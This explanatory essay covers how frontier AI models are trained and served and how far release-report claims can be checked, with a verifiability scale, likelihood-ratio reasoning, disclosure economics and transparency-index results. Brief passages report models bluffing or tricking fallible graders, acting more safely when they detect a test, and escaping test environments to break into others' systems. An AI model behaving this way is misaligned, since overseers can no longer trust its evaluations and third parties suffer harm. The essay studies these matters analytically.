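# Evidence and Company Self-Reports in Frontier AI Model Releases: Reward Weights, Production Routing and Checkable Disclosure

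## How a model is trained, released and served

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek build the most capable of these models, known as frontier models, and usually publish a release report with each one. The report covers some combination of how the company built the model, how the model did on tests and what dangers the company looked for. Anyone with access to the model can check part of this, but only the company can confirm the rest, including most of what the report says about training. To tell which claims can be checked, a reader needs to know something about how a model is trained and what lies between the finished model and a person who types a question.

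DeepSeek-V4, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, is a convenient example because DeepSeek published both the parameters and a long technical account. The larger of the two models, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at any one time. The details of its training come from the company's own report, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

### From raw text to a base model

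Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes a large body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or fragment of a word). The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, in sequences of about 4,000 tokens at first and up to a million by the end. DeepSeek describes the text by category (mathematics, code, web pages, long documents such as scientific papers) and mentions filtering out mass-produced web pages.

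The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Everything done to it afterwards is called post-training.

DeepSeek began post-training by training a separate specialist model from the base for each of several domains, including mathematics, coding and agent work (tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps). Each specialist first went through supervised fine-tuning, which is more predictive training on selected examples from its domain, and then through reinforcement learning.

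### What a reward is

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a grader gives it a numerical score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model can learn this way without an example answer to copy.

DeepSeek used the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. If a model gets three of eight attempts at an algebra problem right, training makes those three more likely and the other five less likely. Over many prompts, the model learns to do whatever earns reward, whether or not the reward's designers intended it.

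The grader can be quite simple when a task has a checkable result. For these tasks, DeepSeek used fixed rules and test cases, since a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code to see if it works. Essays can't be checked this way, and the older solution was a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to output a single score. For V4, DeepSeek dropped the reward model and had the model being trained also judge answers using rubrics, while training it to judge better. The company calls the resulting scores highly robust, which may be true, but the claim is about graders that ran inside its own training process. DeepSeek also included length in the reward, penalising long answers to different degrees to produce models that reason briefly and models that reason at length.

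Companies also use rewards to discourage flattery and bluffing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored GPT-5's answers during training for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, and used the score as a reward signal. It also gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that they were. It added these tasks because models can learn to bluff or to trick a fallible grader, since a successful trick earns the same reward as an honest success.

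One answer may therefore receive separate scores for correctness, tone, length and so on. Someone has to choose the reward weights, which are the numbers that set how much each score counts.

### Distillation and the final checkpoint

DeepSeek then merged its specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from one or more teacher models. At every token, the training program compares the student's probabilities for all possible next tokens with a teacher's, and shifts the student towards the teacher. The mathematics specialist mainly guides the student on mathematics, and the coding specialist on code. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers.

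Each teacher in this procedure also has a weight, which *DeepSeek-V4* describes as "typically determined by the relative importance of the expert". The passage gives no values for these weights. The account of pretraining does give values for the weight of one auxiliary training objective, which was 0.3 for most of the run and 0.1 near the end.

In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace this recipe to Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2 of January 2026. OpenAI's InstructGPT, in 2022, used only fine-tuning, one reward model and one round of reinforcement learning. Lambert and Timbers attribute the change partly to conflict between goals: when a company mixes mathematics, coding and agent tasks in a single run of reinforcement learning, gains in one eventually cause losses in another. Not every developer has adopted the recipe. The developer of MAI-Thinking-1, for instance,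 consolidated its specialists by fine-tuning on their written answers, then ran reinforcement learning again.

The order of the stages also varies. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a small model that learned from a larger one, Muse Spark, from the start of pretraining. Meta then fine-tuned the small model and applied on-policy distillation before reinforcement learning. The term "distillation" is used loosely. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers distinguishes merging a company's own specialist models from copying a competitor's closed model, and suspects that Chinese laboratories do both.

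Throughout training, the company saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, and decides which copy becomes "the model". At the end of Muse Glimmer's pretraining, Meta had 84 recent checkpoints, tried several ways of combining them, and continued with an average of four. Companies may also keep variants of the main model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "snapshots" from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Anthropic says its test results come from the final snapshots unless it indicates otherwise.

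### From a checkpoint to a service

A checkpoint is a set of files. People use it through a service, either an app or an application programming interface (API) that lets other programs send requests. The company adds several layers between the files and the user, and each can change the answer while the checkpoint stays the same.

The first is the system prompt, text that the company or a developer places ahead of the user's message. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

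An effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. V4-Pro has three modes, and in the highest mode DeepSeek adds a system prompt instruction to reason exhaustively. In its own reasoning and knowledge tests, the company limited the context to 8,000 tokens in the lowest mode and 384,000 in the highest. *DeepSeek-V4* reports its headline scores for "DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max", which is V4-Pro in its highest mode rather than a separate model, so people who use a lower mode should not expect those scores.

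A company can also store each parameter with fewer bits, a step called quantization, which saves memory and speeds up the service but introduces rounding errors. DeepSeek keeps a large share of V4's parameters at 4 bits and also rounded them during post-training so that the model could adapt to the lower precision. Meta published Muse Glimmer both at full precision and at about 4 bits. A benchmark score for one version is good evidence of how the other performs, but it doesn't measure the other's performance.

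Safety classifiers are automatic checks that look for dangerous requests or answers. They may block a request or hand it to another model, which is known as a fallback. Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 to send requests flagged by its cybersecurity classifiers to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company reported that, as a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. The newer Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to Mythos.

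A service may contain a router, which picks the model for each request. At launch, GPT-5 consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. Smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit.

### The documents

Three types of release report are common, and in each case the developer writes it.

A technical report explains how the company built the model. It describes the architecture, training stages and benchmark results, usually in considerable engineering detail. DeepSeek's report is an example, and Google's Gemini 2.5 report follows a similar order, covering architecture and training, then performance, then safety.

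A model card is a short summary of a model under fixed headings. According to *AI System Disclosures*, a page from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, developers adopted model cards voluntarily, often referring to a paper by Margaret Mitchell that proposed which sections a card should have. The card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists inputs and outputs, intended uses, benchmark scores and safety results. Its "Training Dataset" section refers the reader to the previous model's card.

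A system card mostly covers safety and capability tests. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, with about half a page on training data and process. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has three short paragraphs under "Model Data and Training", one of which is about the comparison figures for older models. European law also requires a public summary of training content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* gives the amount of audio as a ticked box for "more than 1 million hours", the highest of three bands.

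System cards tend to appear on the day of release, and they change afterwards, so a quotation from one needs a date. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026 and revised it on three later days that month, once to correct health benchmark scores that came from a misconfigured test. Technical reports can come much later. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that a 17-page model card from the Gemini 2.5 series came with a promise of one detailed technical report per model family once the series was generally available.

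### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

What outsiders can do with any of these documents depends on what the company released along with them.

| Kind of model | What the developer provides | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Access through an app or API | Send requests and study the answers |
| Open-weight | The trained parameters | Run a known checkpoint, repeat tests on it, adapt it, examine its internals |
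| Fully open | Parameters, training data and code, often with intermediate checkpoints | Search the data, compare one training stage with the next, rerun parts of the training |

Developers do not always keep to these labels. Meta calls Muse Glimmer "open-source", but it lists only weights for release, so the model is open-weight. DeepSeek-V4 is also open-weight. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), from Ai2, a research institute that publishes fully open models, says that open weights let people use and adapt a model, while data, code and methods let them understand how it works.

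*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested whether post-training makes models invent more references, which requires comparing the same model before and after post-training. The study used three model families with public checkpoints from four stages, beginning with the base model. It could not use closed models for the main test because their developers offer no base model.

Fully open releases disclose more about training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) provides every training dataset for download and a checkpoint for each stage of post-training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release that includes the data mixtures. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of research models, lets anyone resume training from any of 386 saved states and regenerate the data used at any step.

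Findings from such models may not carry over to frontier models. Instella-MoE has 16 billion parameters, a hundredth as many as V4-Pro. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the post-training of Ai2's fully open Olmo 3, concedes in the Interconnects conversation that Olmo 3's simple recipe does not represent what the frontier laboratories do. He adds that even a fully documented recipe is hard to modify and study.

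### Two gaps

A release report for a frontier model describes a training process that almost nobody outside the company saw. Anyone who downloads V4-Pro can confirm its number of parameters, but not whether DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, what the graders rewarded or how much weight each teacher was given. With a closed model, an outsider cannot even count the parameters.

The other gap is between the checkpoint the company tested and the service people use. OpenAI ran its safety benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra on the model without system-level safeguards. This is useful because it shows how the model behaves if those safeguards fail, but the scores describe a configuration that ordinary users do not encounter. OpenAI also offered GPT-5's reasoning model in ChatGPT with a setting that spends more computation on each answer. It did not repeat the safety evaluations for that setting,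 judging the results for the standard setting to be "strong proxies". OpenAI also cautions that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch, so comparisons can change over time.

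## What makes a company's claim count as evidence

The claims in a release report differ in who could prove them wrong. Anyone who downloads V4-Pro could expose a false parameter count, but a false token count could probably be exposed only by DeepSeek's employees. Claims fall into five levels according to what could refute them.

| Level | What the claim rests on | Who could refute it |
|---|---|---|
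| 1 | Released weights, code or data | Anyone with the files and enough computing power |
| 2 | An independent party's measurement through ordinary access | Any other user of the model |
| 3 | Confirmation by an outsider with privileged access | Another outsider, if the company grants the same access |
| 4 | The company's own result, reported with its method | Employees; outsiders can only criticise the method |
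| 5 | The company's assertion | Employees |

A claim at level 5 may well be true. The levels only rank how easily someone would find out if a claim were false. They apply to single claims, so one paragraph of a report can contain claims at several levels.

### A sentence from each level

The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six fully open models from an institute at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The statement that the smallest "uses a 64,256-token vocabulary" is a level 1 claim because anyone can download the model and count the tokens. The team also released 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the logs of 58 training runs, so many of its statements about training are also level 1, though they are harder to check. Few people could afford to repeat a run on 22 trillion tokens, but a sceptic can search the data or compare a checkpoint with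 the logs.

Level 2 claims are scarce in release reports because outsiders usually get ordinary access to a model only on the day it comes out. A report may, however, contain measurements of a competitor's model. The K2 Team writes that on Toolathlon-Verified, an agent benchmark, its largest model "surpasses GPT-5.6 Terra", which is an OpenAI model. This is a level 2 claim about Terra provided that the team ran Terra itself. A score copied from OpenAI would still be OpenAI's self-report. Even if the K2 Team's measurement is independent, it is not disinterested, since the team gains if Terra does badly. Outsiders who test a closed model need to record which version they used. The experiment in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tied every request to a dated snapshot of the model. When a developer retired a snapshot partway through, the researchers also ran the replacement and reported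 the two separately.

One example of level 3 is the sentence "Customers with early access ran their own tests on Fable 5" in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These customers could test the model before the public could, but the example is weak because Anthropic chose them and decided which of their comments to print. Professional evaluators are better placed, but they too often get limited access, little information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Readers therefore need to know what outside testers saw as well as what they concluded.

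The same announcement contains a level 4 claim. Anthropic's automated assessment found that misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, such as deception, was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". Readers can criticise the method, which the system card describes, but they have only Anthropic's word for the result. In the next sentence, Anthropic says that Fable 5 will be similar because it is the same underlying model, which is a reasonable inference but not a measurement.

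Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, trained a model that "outperformed a recent model published in the journal Science" despite being 100 times smaller. The company said it would publish the results in the coming months. Without those results, the claim is at level 5. Publishing them with a method would move the claim to level 4, and releasing the small model would let anyone check it.

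A claim's level depends on what the company released, however simple the fact. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "two configurations" of one model. Anyone could check this by comparing the two sets of model files, but Anthropic has not released them, so the statement is at level 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The K2 Team's equivalent disclosures are all at level 1.

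Even a reproducible result may not support the conclusion a company draws from it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what exactly the company claims, what it tested, and whether the test is good evidence for the claim. An outsider who reruns a coding benchmark and gets the same score may still doubt that the model is good at software engineering.

### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

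The levels are a rough guide to how much a reader should believe. A more exact measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the company would publish a given report if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would publish the same report if the claim were false:

likelihood ratio = P(report, if the claim is true) ÷ P(report, if the claim is false)

To update a belief, the reader multiplies the odds before seeing the report by this ratio. Milgrom (1981) proved in *Good News and Bad News* that one observation is more favourable than another, whatever the reader believed beforehand, if and only if it has the higher likelihood ratio in favour of better quality over worse. News that is equally probable whatever the truth has a ratio of 1, so it is neutral and leaves the odds unchanged. Anthropic's statement that the model behind Fable 5.1 "advances the frontier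 in coding, knowledge work, and problem-solving" is close to neutral, because a company would probably write something like this about almost any new flagship model.

As an illustration, suppose a company says that a new training method has improved its model, and a reader is initially 50% confident that it has. If the company would publish such a gain with probability 0.95 if it were real and 0.60 if it were not, the ratio is about 1.6, and the reader should now be 61% confident. Suppose an independent group that fixed its test protocol in advance also reports a gain, which it would do with probability 0.90 if the gain were real and 0.10 if it were not. That ratio is 9, so this report alone would justify 90% confidence. Together, the two reports give odds of about 14 to 1, or 93% confidence, which is only three percentage points more than the independent report alone.

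A company can reach a figure as high as 0.60 without being dishonest. Suppose it tries nine different tests, each with a one-in-ten chance of showing a gain that isn't there, and publishes whichever looks best. The chance that at least one test shows a false gain is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%, even though each test has the same false alarm rate as the independent group's. The company's evidence is weaker because it can choose among the tests afterwards, which fixing the protocol in advance would prevent.

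In selective reporting, every published number is correct but the selection misleads. Milgrom analysed a version in which a salesman has a certain number of facts about a product and cannot lie about them, but the buyer has time for only a few. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A reader could treat a benchmark table in the same way. If a company ran 40 benchmarks and printed 12, the reader should assume that the other 28 results are no more favourable than the weakest of the 12. This works only if the reader knows that the company ran 40. Milgrom's buyer knows how many facts exist, and Milgrom left the harder case, in which the buyer does not, for others to study.

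Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that errors in the two reports are independent. If the outside group uses the company's own harness, or if the test questions leaked into the training data, the same flaw can produce both results. If the second test only repeats the first one's mistake, the reader's estimate should stay at 61%.

Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model may be able to tell a safety test from real use and behave differently, for instance more safely. This ability, called evaluation awareness, makes a reassuring result more probable even when the model is unsafe, which lowers the ratio. An independent tester with ordinary access has the same problem as the company.

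### Admissions against interest

A company usually gains from reporting an improvement and loses from reporting a fault, so the two kinds of report have very different ratios. Suppose a company would disclose a real fault with probability 0.30 and would report a fault that never happened with probability 0.01. The ratio is 30, which raises a reader's probability that the fault is real from 50% to 97%. This company conceals most of its faults, but its admission of one is far stronger evidence than the boast in the earlier example.

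American courts rely on similar reasoning. They generally exclude hearsay, meaning second-hand accounts of what someone said out of court. But the *Federal Rules of Evidence* make an exception for a statement so contrary to the speaker's financial or legal interest that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The committee behind the federal rule reasoned that people do not make damaging statements about themselves "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true", as quoted in a report from the New Jersey Courts.

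Similar reasoning applies to the incidents in Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?*, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each admitted that models still under study had escaped their test environments and broken into systems belonging to others. Holz points out that nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered, reproduced or verified the incidents. The disclosures therefore rank low on the scale of levels, but it is hard to see why three companies would invent break-ins by their own models.

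However, the rule covers only remarks that individually damage the speaker, as the US Supreme Court held in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had caught Reginald Harris with 19 kilograms of cocaine, and he admitted transporting the drugs but said they belonged to a man named Williamson. The Court observed that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth", and parts of Harris's first account had been false. By the same logic, a company's admission that a model escaped its test environment is good evidence that the model escaped, but not that the damage was small, even if the company says so in the next line.

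An admission may also benefit whoever makes it. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (1981) quoted the federal committee's warning that someone in custody may confess and implicate another person out of "a desire to curry favor with the authorities". A company that expects regulation might likewise admit a minor fault to appear candid.

When an AI company admits that its model is dangerous, it can also advertise how capable the model is. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and began a project to help defenders fix the vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models the situation as a game in which a laboratory with verifiable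 evidence of a danger can publish it or stay silent. A warning prompts defenders to act, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, which may lead a rival to speed up. Ding finds that warnings provoke some acceleration whenever dangerous findings are a strong enough sign of progress. The most advanced laboratories lose most when rivals speed up, so they stay silent more often, and a voluntary warning therefore implies less progress than a finding picked at random.

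Ding assumes that evidence is verifiable, so laboratories can't invent a danger. Without this assumption, the admission rule is doubtful, because a company that benefits from seeming advanced has some reason to exaggerate how dangerous its model is. A claim of danger at level 4 or 5 therefore deserves some of the skepticism that readers apply to a boast. A model that compromises other people's systems is evidently capable, so the incidents Holz describes are open to the same suspicion, though to a lesser degree.

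Finally, a sincere admission can be mistaken. Two days after publishing the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures that gave the wrong model name. It also corrected its statement of which effort setting had produced Fable 5's best result on one benchmark. Nothing suggests a motive for these errors, and there is no reason to expect fewer of them when a company describes its models' faults.

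### What silence shows

If admissions are informative, a reader may also learn from what a company leaves out. Economists have argued that a company's silence should reveal everything it is withholding.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet but may not lie. If buyers at first assume that a silent seller has an average box of 50, every seller with more than 50 does better by disclosing the number. Once they do, the sellers who remain silent have 50 or fewer apples, about 25 on average, so those with more than 25 now have a reason to disclose. This repeats until buyers assume that a silent seller's box is empty, and every seller with any apples discloses the number. Economists call this process unravelling.

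Milgrom reached the same result with a shorter argument. A seller never chooses a report that leaves buyers with a lower estimate than the truth would, so buyers never underestimate a seller's quality. Because rational buyers' estimates must be right on average, they can't overestimate any seller's quality either, so each seller's report reveals the true quality.

Both arguments hold only if disclosure is free and true statements can be checked. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", a claim too vague for anyone to verify. Such claims do not start an unravelling, because bad doctors can make them too.

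In 1983, Robert Verrecchia replied that disclosure often has a cost, for example because competitors can use the information. The higher the cost, the less buyers can infer from silence. Suppose that revealing the number of apples in Grossman's box costs the seller the value of 10 apples. A seller with 15 apples who discloses the number ends up with the value of 5, and would rather stay silent if buyers value an undisclosed box at more than that. The process now stops at 20 apples. Sellers with more than 20 disclose the number, those with fewer stay silent, and buyers value an undisclosed box at 10 apples, the average among silent sellers. At a cost of 30, sellers with fewer than 60 apples stay silent and buyers value an undisclosed box at 30. At a cost of 50, nobody discloses and buyers learn nothing from silence.

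Costs do not always have this effect. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that if very bad outcomes are common enough, buyers may judge silence so harshly that every firm pays to disclose. But in most settings, the cost varies from firm to firm and outsiders don't know it. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and estimated costs that were high on average and varied widely. This variation helps explain why firms sometimes volunteer bad news, since a firm with low costs may disclose a result that another would hide.

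A seller may also stay silent because they don't know what's in their box. Ronald Dye explored this possibility in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, which is about why managers withhold facts that would be of no use to a competitor. If half of all sellers have never looked inside their box, and buyers can't tell which, buyers will value a silent seller's box at about 41 apples. Sellers who know they have fewer can then stay silent and pass for sellers who haven't looked.

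People also draw weaker conclusions from silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of release reports get little such feedback, because they seldom find out what a company left out.

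### Trade secrets in training

If the unravelling argument applied to reward weights, a company with sensible weights would publish them, and readers would assume the worst about any company that did not. Companies reply with a version of Verrecchia's argument. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) quotes one developer's explanation that figures for computation and parameters "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" when combined with other details. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) gives the general objection that competitors would free-ride on a company's investment, and that companies would then invest less. The paper calls this objection a "trope", and it is certainly convenient for companies. But the harm to them is real, because a reinforcement learning recipe that took many expensive experiments to find may be only a few lines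 long and easy to copy.

Companies face other obstacles to disclosure besides cost. An outsider could not verify a closed model's reward weights, and even an open-weight model's finished parameters would not be enough to check them, so a company with good reward weights has no easy way to prove it. Readers also don't agree on which weights are better. Grossman's buyers all prefer more apples, but few people could say whether a weight of 0.2 on brevity is better than 0.4. Without a recognised best, no company has a reason to disclose first and start the unravelling. The company may not know which weight is better either, if it never trained comparison models. Firms that build products on another company's model often have no information to disclose. Vendors interviewed for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of AI systems sold to governments, said they lacked access to facts about training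 data and model internals even when agencies asked.

A company's silence about its exact reward weights is weak evidence that it has something to hide. If a company with a sound recipe would withhold them with probability 0.95, and a company with something to hide would withhold them with probability 0.99, a reader who starts at even odds should end up about 51% confident that the company has something to hide.

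Trade secrecy is a poor explanation for leaving out facts that would help competitors little, such as how many benchmarks a company ran before choosing which to print, or whether the scores came from the configuration that customers use. Readers have better reason to suspect, as Grossman's buyer would, that the missing facts are unfavorable. Most of the harm Verrecchia described comes from competitors seeing the information. A company can avoid much of that harm by showing its reward weights in confidence to an outside evaluator, so refusing to do even that is stronger grounds for suspicion than leaving them out of a public report.

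## What release reports say and leave out about post-training

Since 2023, a group of researchers based mainly at Stanford, Princeton and MIT has scored AI companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the third edition and covers 13 companies. (Foundation models are large models on which other products are built.) No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the scores describe older models, such as DeepSeek-R1, Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. The scores are still useful because the researchers held every company to the same standard, including on some aspects of post-training.

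### How the Index works

The Index consists of 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about whether a company has disclosed something, such as the size of its training data. Each yes earns one point. Thirty-four indicators concern what went into the model (data, computing power and training methods), 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

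For the 2025 edition, the researchers asked 23 companies to submit a report covering all 100 indicators, and seven did. The researchers wrote reports for six more companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public documents and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies then saw their scores and could reply, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

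A point shows that a company disclosed something, but not that the disclosure was true. IBM, for example, told the researchers that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments. Hardly any other company gives such a figure, but outsiders can't confirm IBM's, so it is a level 5 claim on the scale in the previous section. On some indicators, a company can earn the point by stating that it doesn't have the information and naming the supplier that does.

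Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts in. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high, on average, as companies whose reports the researchers wrote. This is partly because they gave the researchers previously unpublished facts. Companies willing to write a report may also be more open in general.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but this probably overstates how much companies cut back. The researchers replaced more than half the indicators, made several others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. They also added four companies, all of which scored below average. However, seven of the nine companies that appeared in both years scored lower in 2025, and some had plainly stopped disclosing information they had shared before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 and named no source in 2025. Meta's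 technical report for Llama 2 listed the categories of harmful behaviour the company had considered. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and disclosed nothing similar elsewhere.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's home page, DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, even though both publish their models' parameters. Meta, which also did so for Llama 4, scored 31. These three scores average about 30. (The paper also gives the average as 25.3 in one passage, which doesn't fit the individual scores.)

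### The indicators on post-training

Ten of the indicators are especially relevant to post-training and to whether customers get the model that the company tested.

| Indicator | What a company must disclose | Companies that did, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | A record of changes to the model | 13 |
| Mitigations taxonomy | The safety measures added in post-training | 8 |
| Capabilities taxonomy | The abilities that post-training was meant to improve | 7 |
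| Quantization | The numerical precision of the model that customers use | 7 |
| Model stages | Every stage of the model's development | About half |
| Model objectives | What each stage trained the model to do, or how it changed the model | About half |
| Mitigations efficacy | Measurements of how well the safety measures work | 3 |
| Data domain composition | The mix of subject areas in the training data | 1 or 2 |
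| Code access | Code that lets others train and run the model | 1 |
| Train-test overlap | How much of the test material was also in the training data | 0 |

The counts for quantization and data domain composition follow from the published scores for the groups of indicators to which they belong.

To earn a point on the capabilities indicator, a company must now list what it specifically optimised for during post-training. In earlier editions, it could earn the point by writing that its language model was capable of "text generation", which the 2025 Index dismisses as not useful. Seven companies met the new requirement, while others listed their models' strengths without making clear whether they had trained the models for them.

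Fewer companies disclosed their training stages and objectives than in earlier editions, and the researchers name Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI as part of the decline. A company could probably meet this disclosure requirement just by writing that it used reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and less harmful, without naming any of the scores that made up the reward.

None of the 100 indicators mentions reward weights, so a company could score 100 and still keep them secret. The indicators also don't cover which graders a company used or basic reinforcement learning settings, such as how many answers the model wrote to each prompt. Training code might reveal these details if it came with the settings from the real run, but only IBM released code for training its model.

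No indicator covers production routing either, including which model answers a request and how often a fallback takes over. The researchers designed the indicators in early 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 with its router, so they may not have expected routing to matter much. The quantization indicator comes closest because it concerns the version of the model that customers get.

Overlap between training and test data is the one item in the table that no company adequately disclosed. A model trained on a benchmark's questions, or on close copies, can score well without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Reinforcement learning may make the problem worse because it suits tasks whose answers a program can check, and many benchmarks use questions of this kind. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied the code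 and prompts needed to repeat them. Repeating a test wouldn't reveal the overlap, since a model trained on the questions would score well again.

Companies disclose much more about how they want their models to behave. On average, they earned 67% of the points for behaviour policies, which cover matters such as what a model may and may not do, and 15% for the properties of their training data. Anthropic earned all of the points for behaviour policies and none for data properties. A reader can therefore often find out what a company was aiming for and how the finished model did on tests, but it is much harder to find out what the company rewarded to get that result.

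### Open weights without an open recipe

Open-weight developers scored higher on average than closed developers, mainly because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The best-known open-weight developers disclosed different things from the closed ones, but not more overall. The table gives each company's total score and the percentage of points it earned in four groups of indicators.

| Company and model | Total score | Model information | Data properties | Risks | Model mitigations |
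|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 (open-weight) | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| DeepSeek, R1 (open-weight) | 32 | 75% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta, Llama 4 (open-weight) | 31 | 75% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 (open-weight) | 26 | 75% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 (closed) | 46 | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 (closed) | 41 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| OpenAI, o3 (closed) | 35 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |

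Model information includes the model's size and architecture, and whether the company derived it from another model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned three of the four points in this category. Their disclosures added less than those scores suggest, because anyone who downloads a model can already see its size and much of its architecture. On training data, which a download doesn't reveal, each company earned only one of the five points, for stating how much data it had used.

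Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed little or nothing about the model itself but earned four of the five points for mitigations, which cover safety measures and their effects. Only these two and IBM published measurements of how well their mitigations worked. None of the 13 companies released enough for an outsider to repeat such measurements.

More recent evidence also suggests that developers who release a model's weights seldom release its full training recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Some releases do include it. Mozilla praises a Swiss consortium for publishing a model's weights, data and training code, and K2-Horizon is another example. But most people who use an open-weight model know little about its post-training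 beyond what its developer chose to disclose.

### Files, numbers and words

A company can disclose a fact about training by releasing a file, giving a number or describing it in words. Outsiders can inspect a file, and they can at least use a number when they try to reproduce the work. An accurate description may still be too vague to reproduce the work from. The following table sorts details from recent release reports by these three forms of disclosure.

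| Document | Files | Numbers | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Parameters | 33 trillion pretraining tokens; context limits used in testing | Kinds of training text; graders; the weight given to each teacher |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Parameters at two levels of precision | 84 recent checkpoints, with four averaged | Order of the training stages |
| GPT-5 system card | None | Test results | Rewards for avoiding flattery and for admitting that a task is impossible; the router |
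| GPT-6 Astra system card and EU summary | None | Test results; hours of audio, as a range | Training data and process, in a few short paragraphs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card | None | Test results | Training data and process, in about half a page |

The five reports give numbers mostly for the scale of training and the performance of the finished model, and describe rewards in words. Even DeepSeek's report does this, though it is by far the most detailed on how post-training works. It gives the weight of one pretraining objective but not the teachers' weights in distillation. The omission might be deliberate, or DeepSeek's engineers may have thought the values would mean little to anyone with different teachers.

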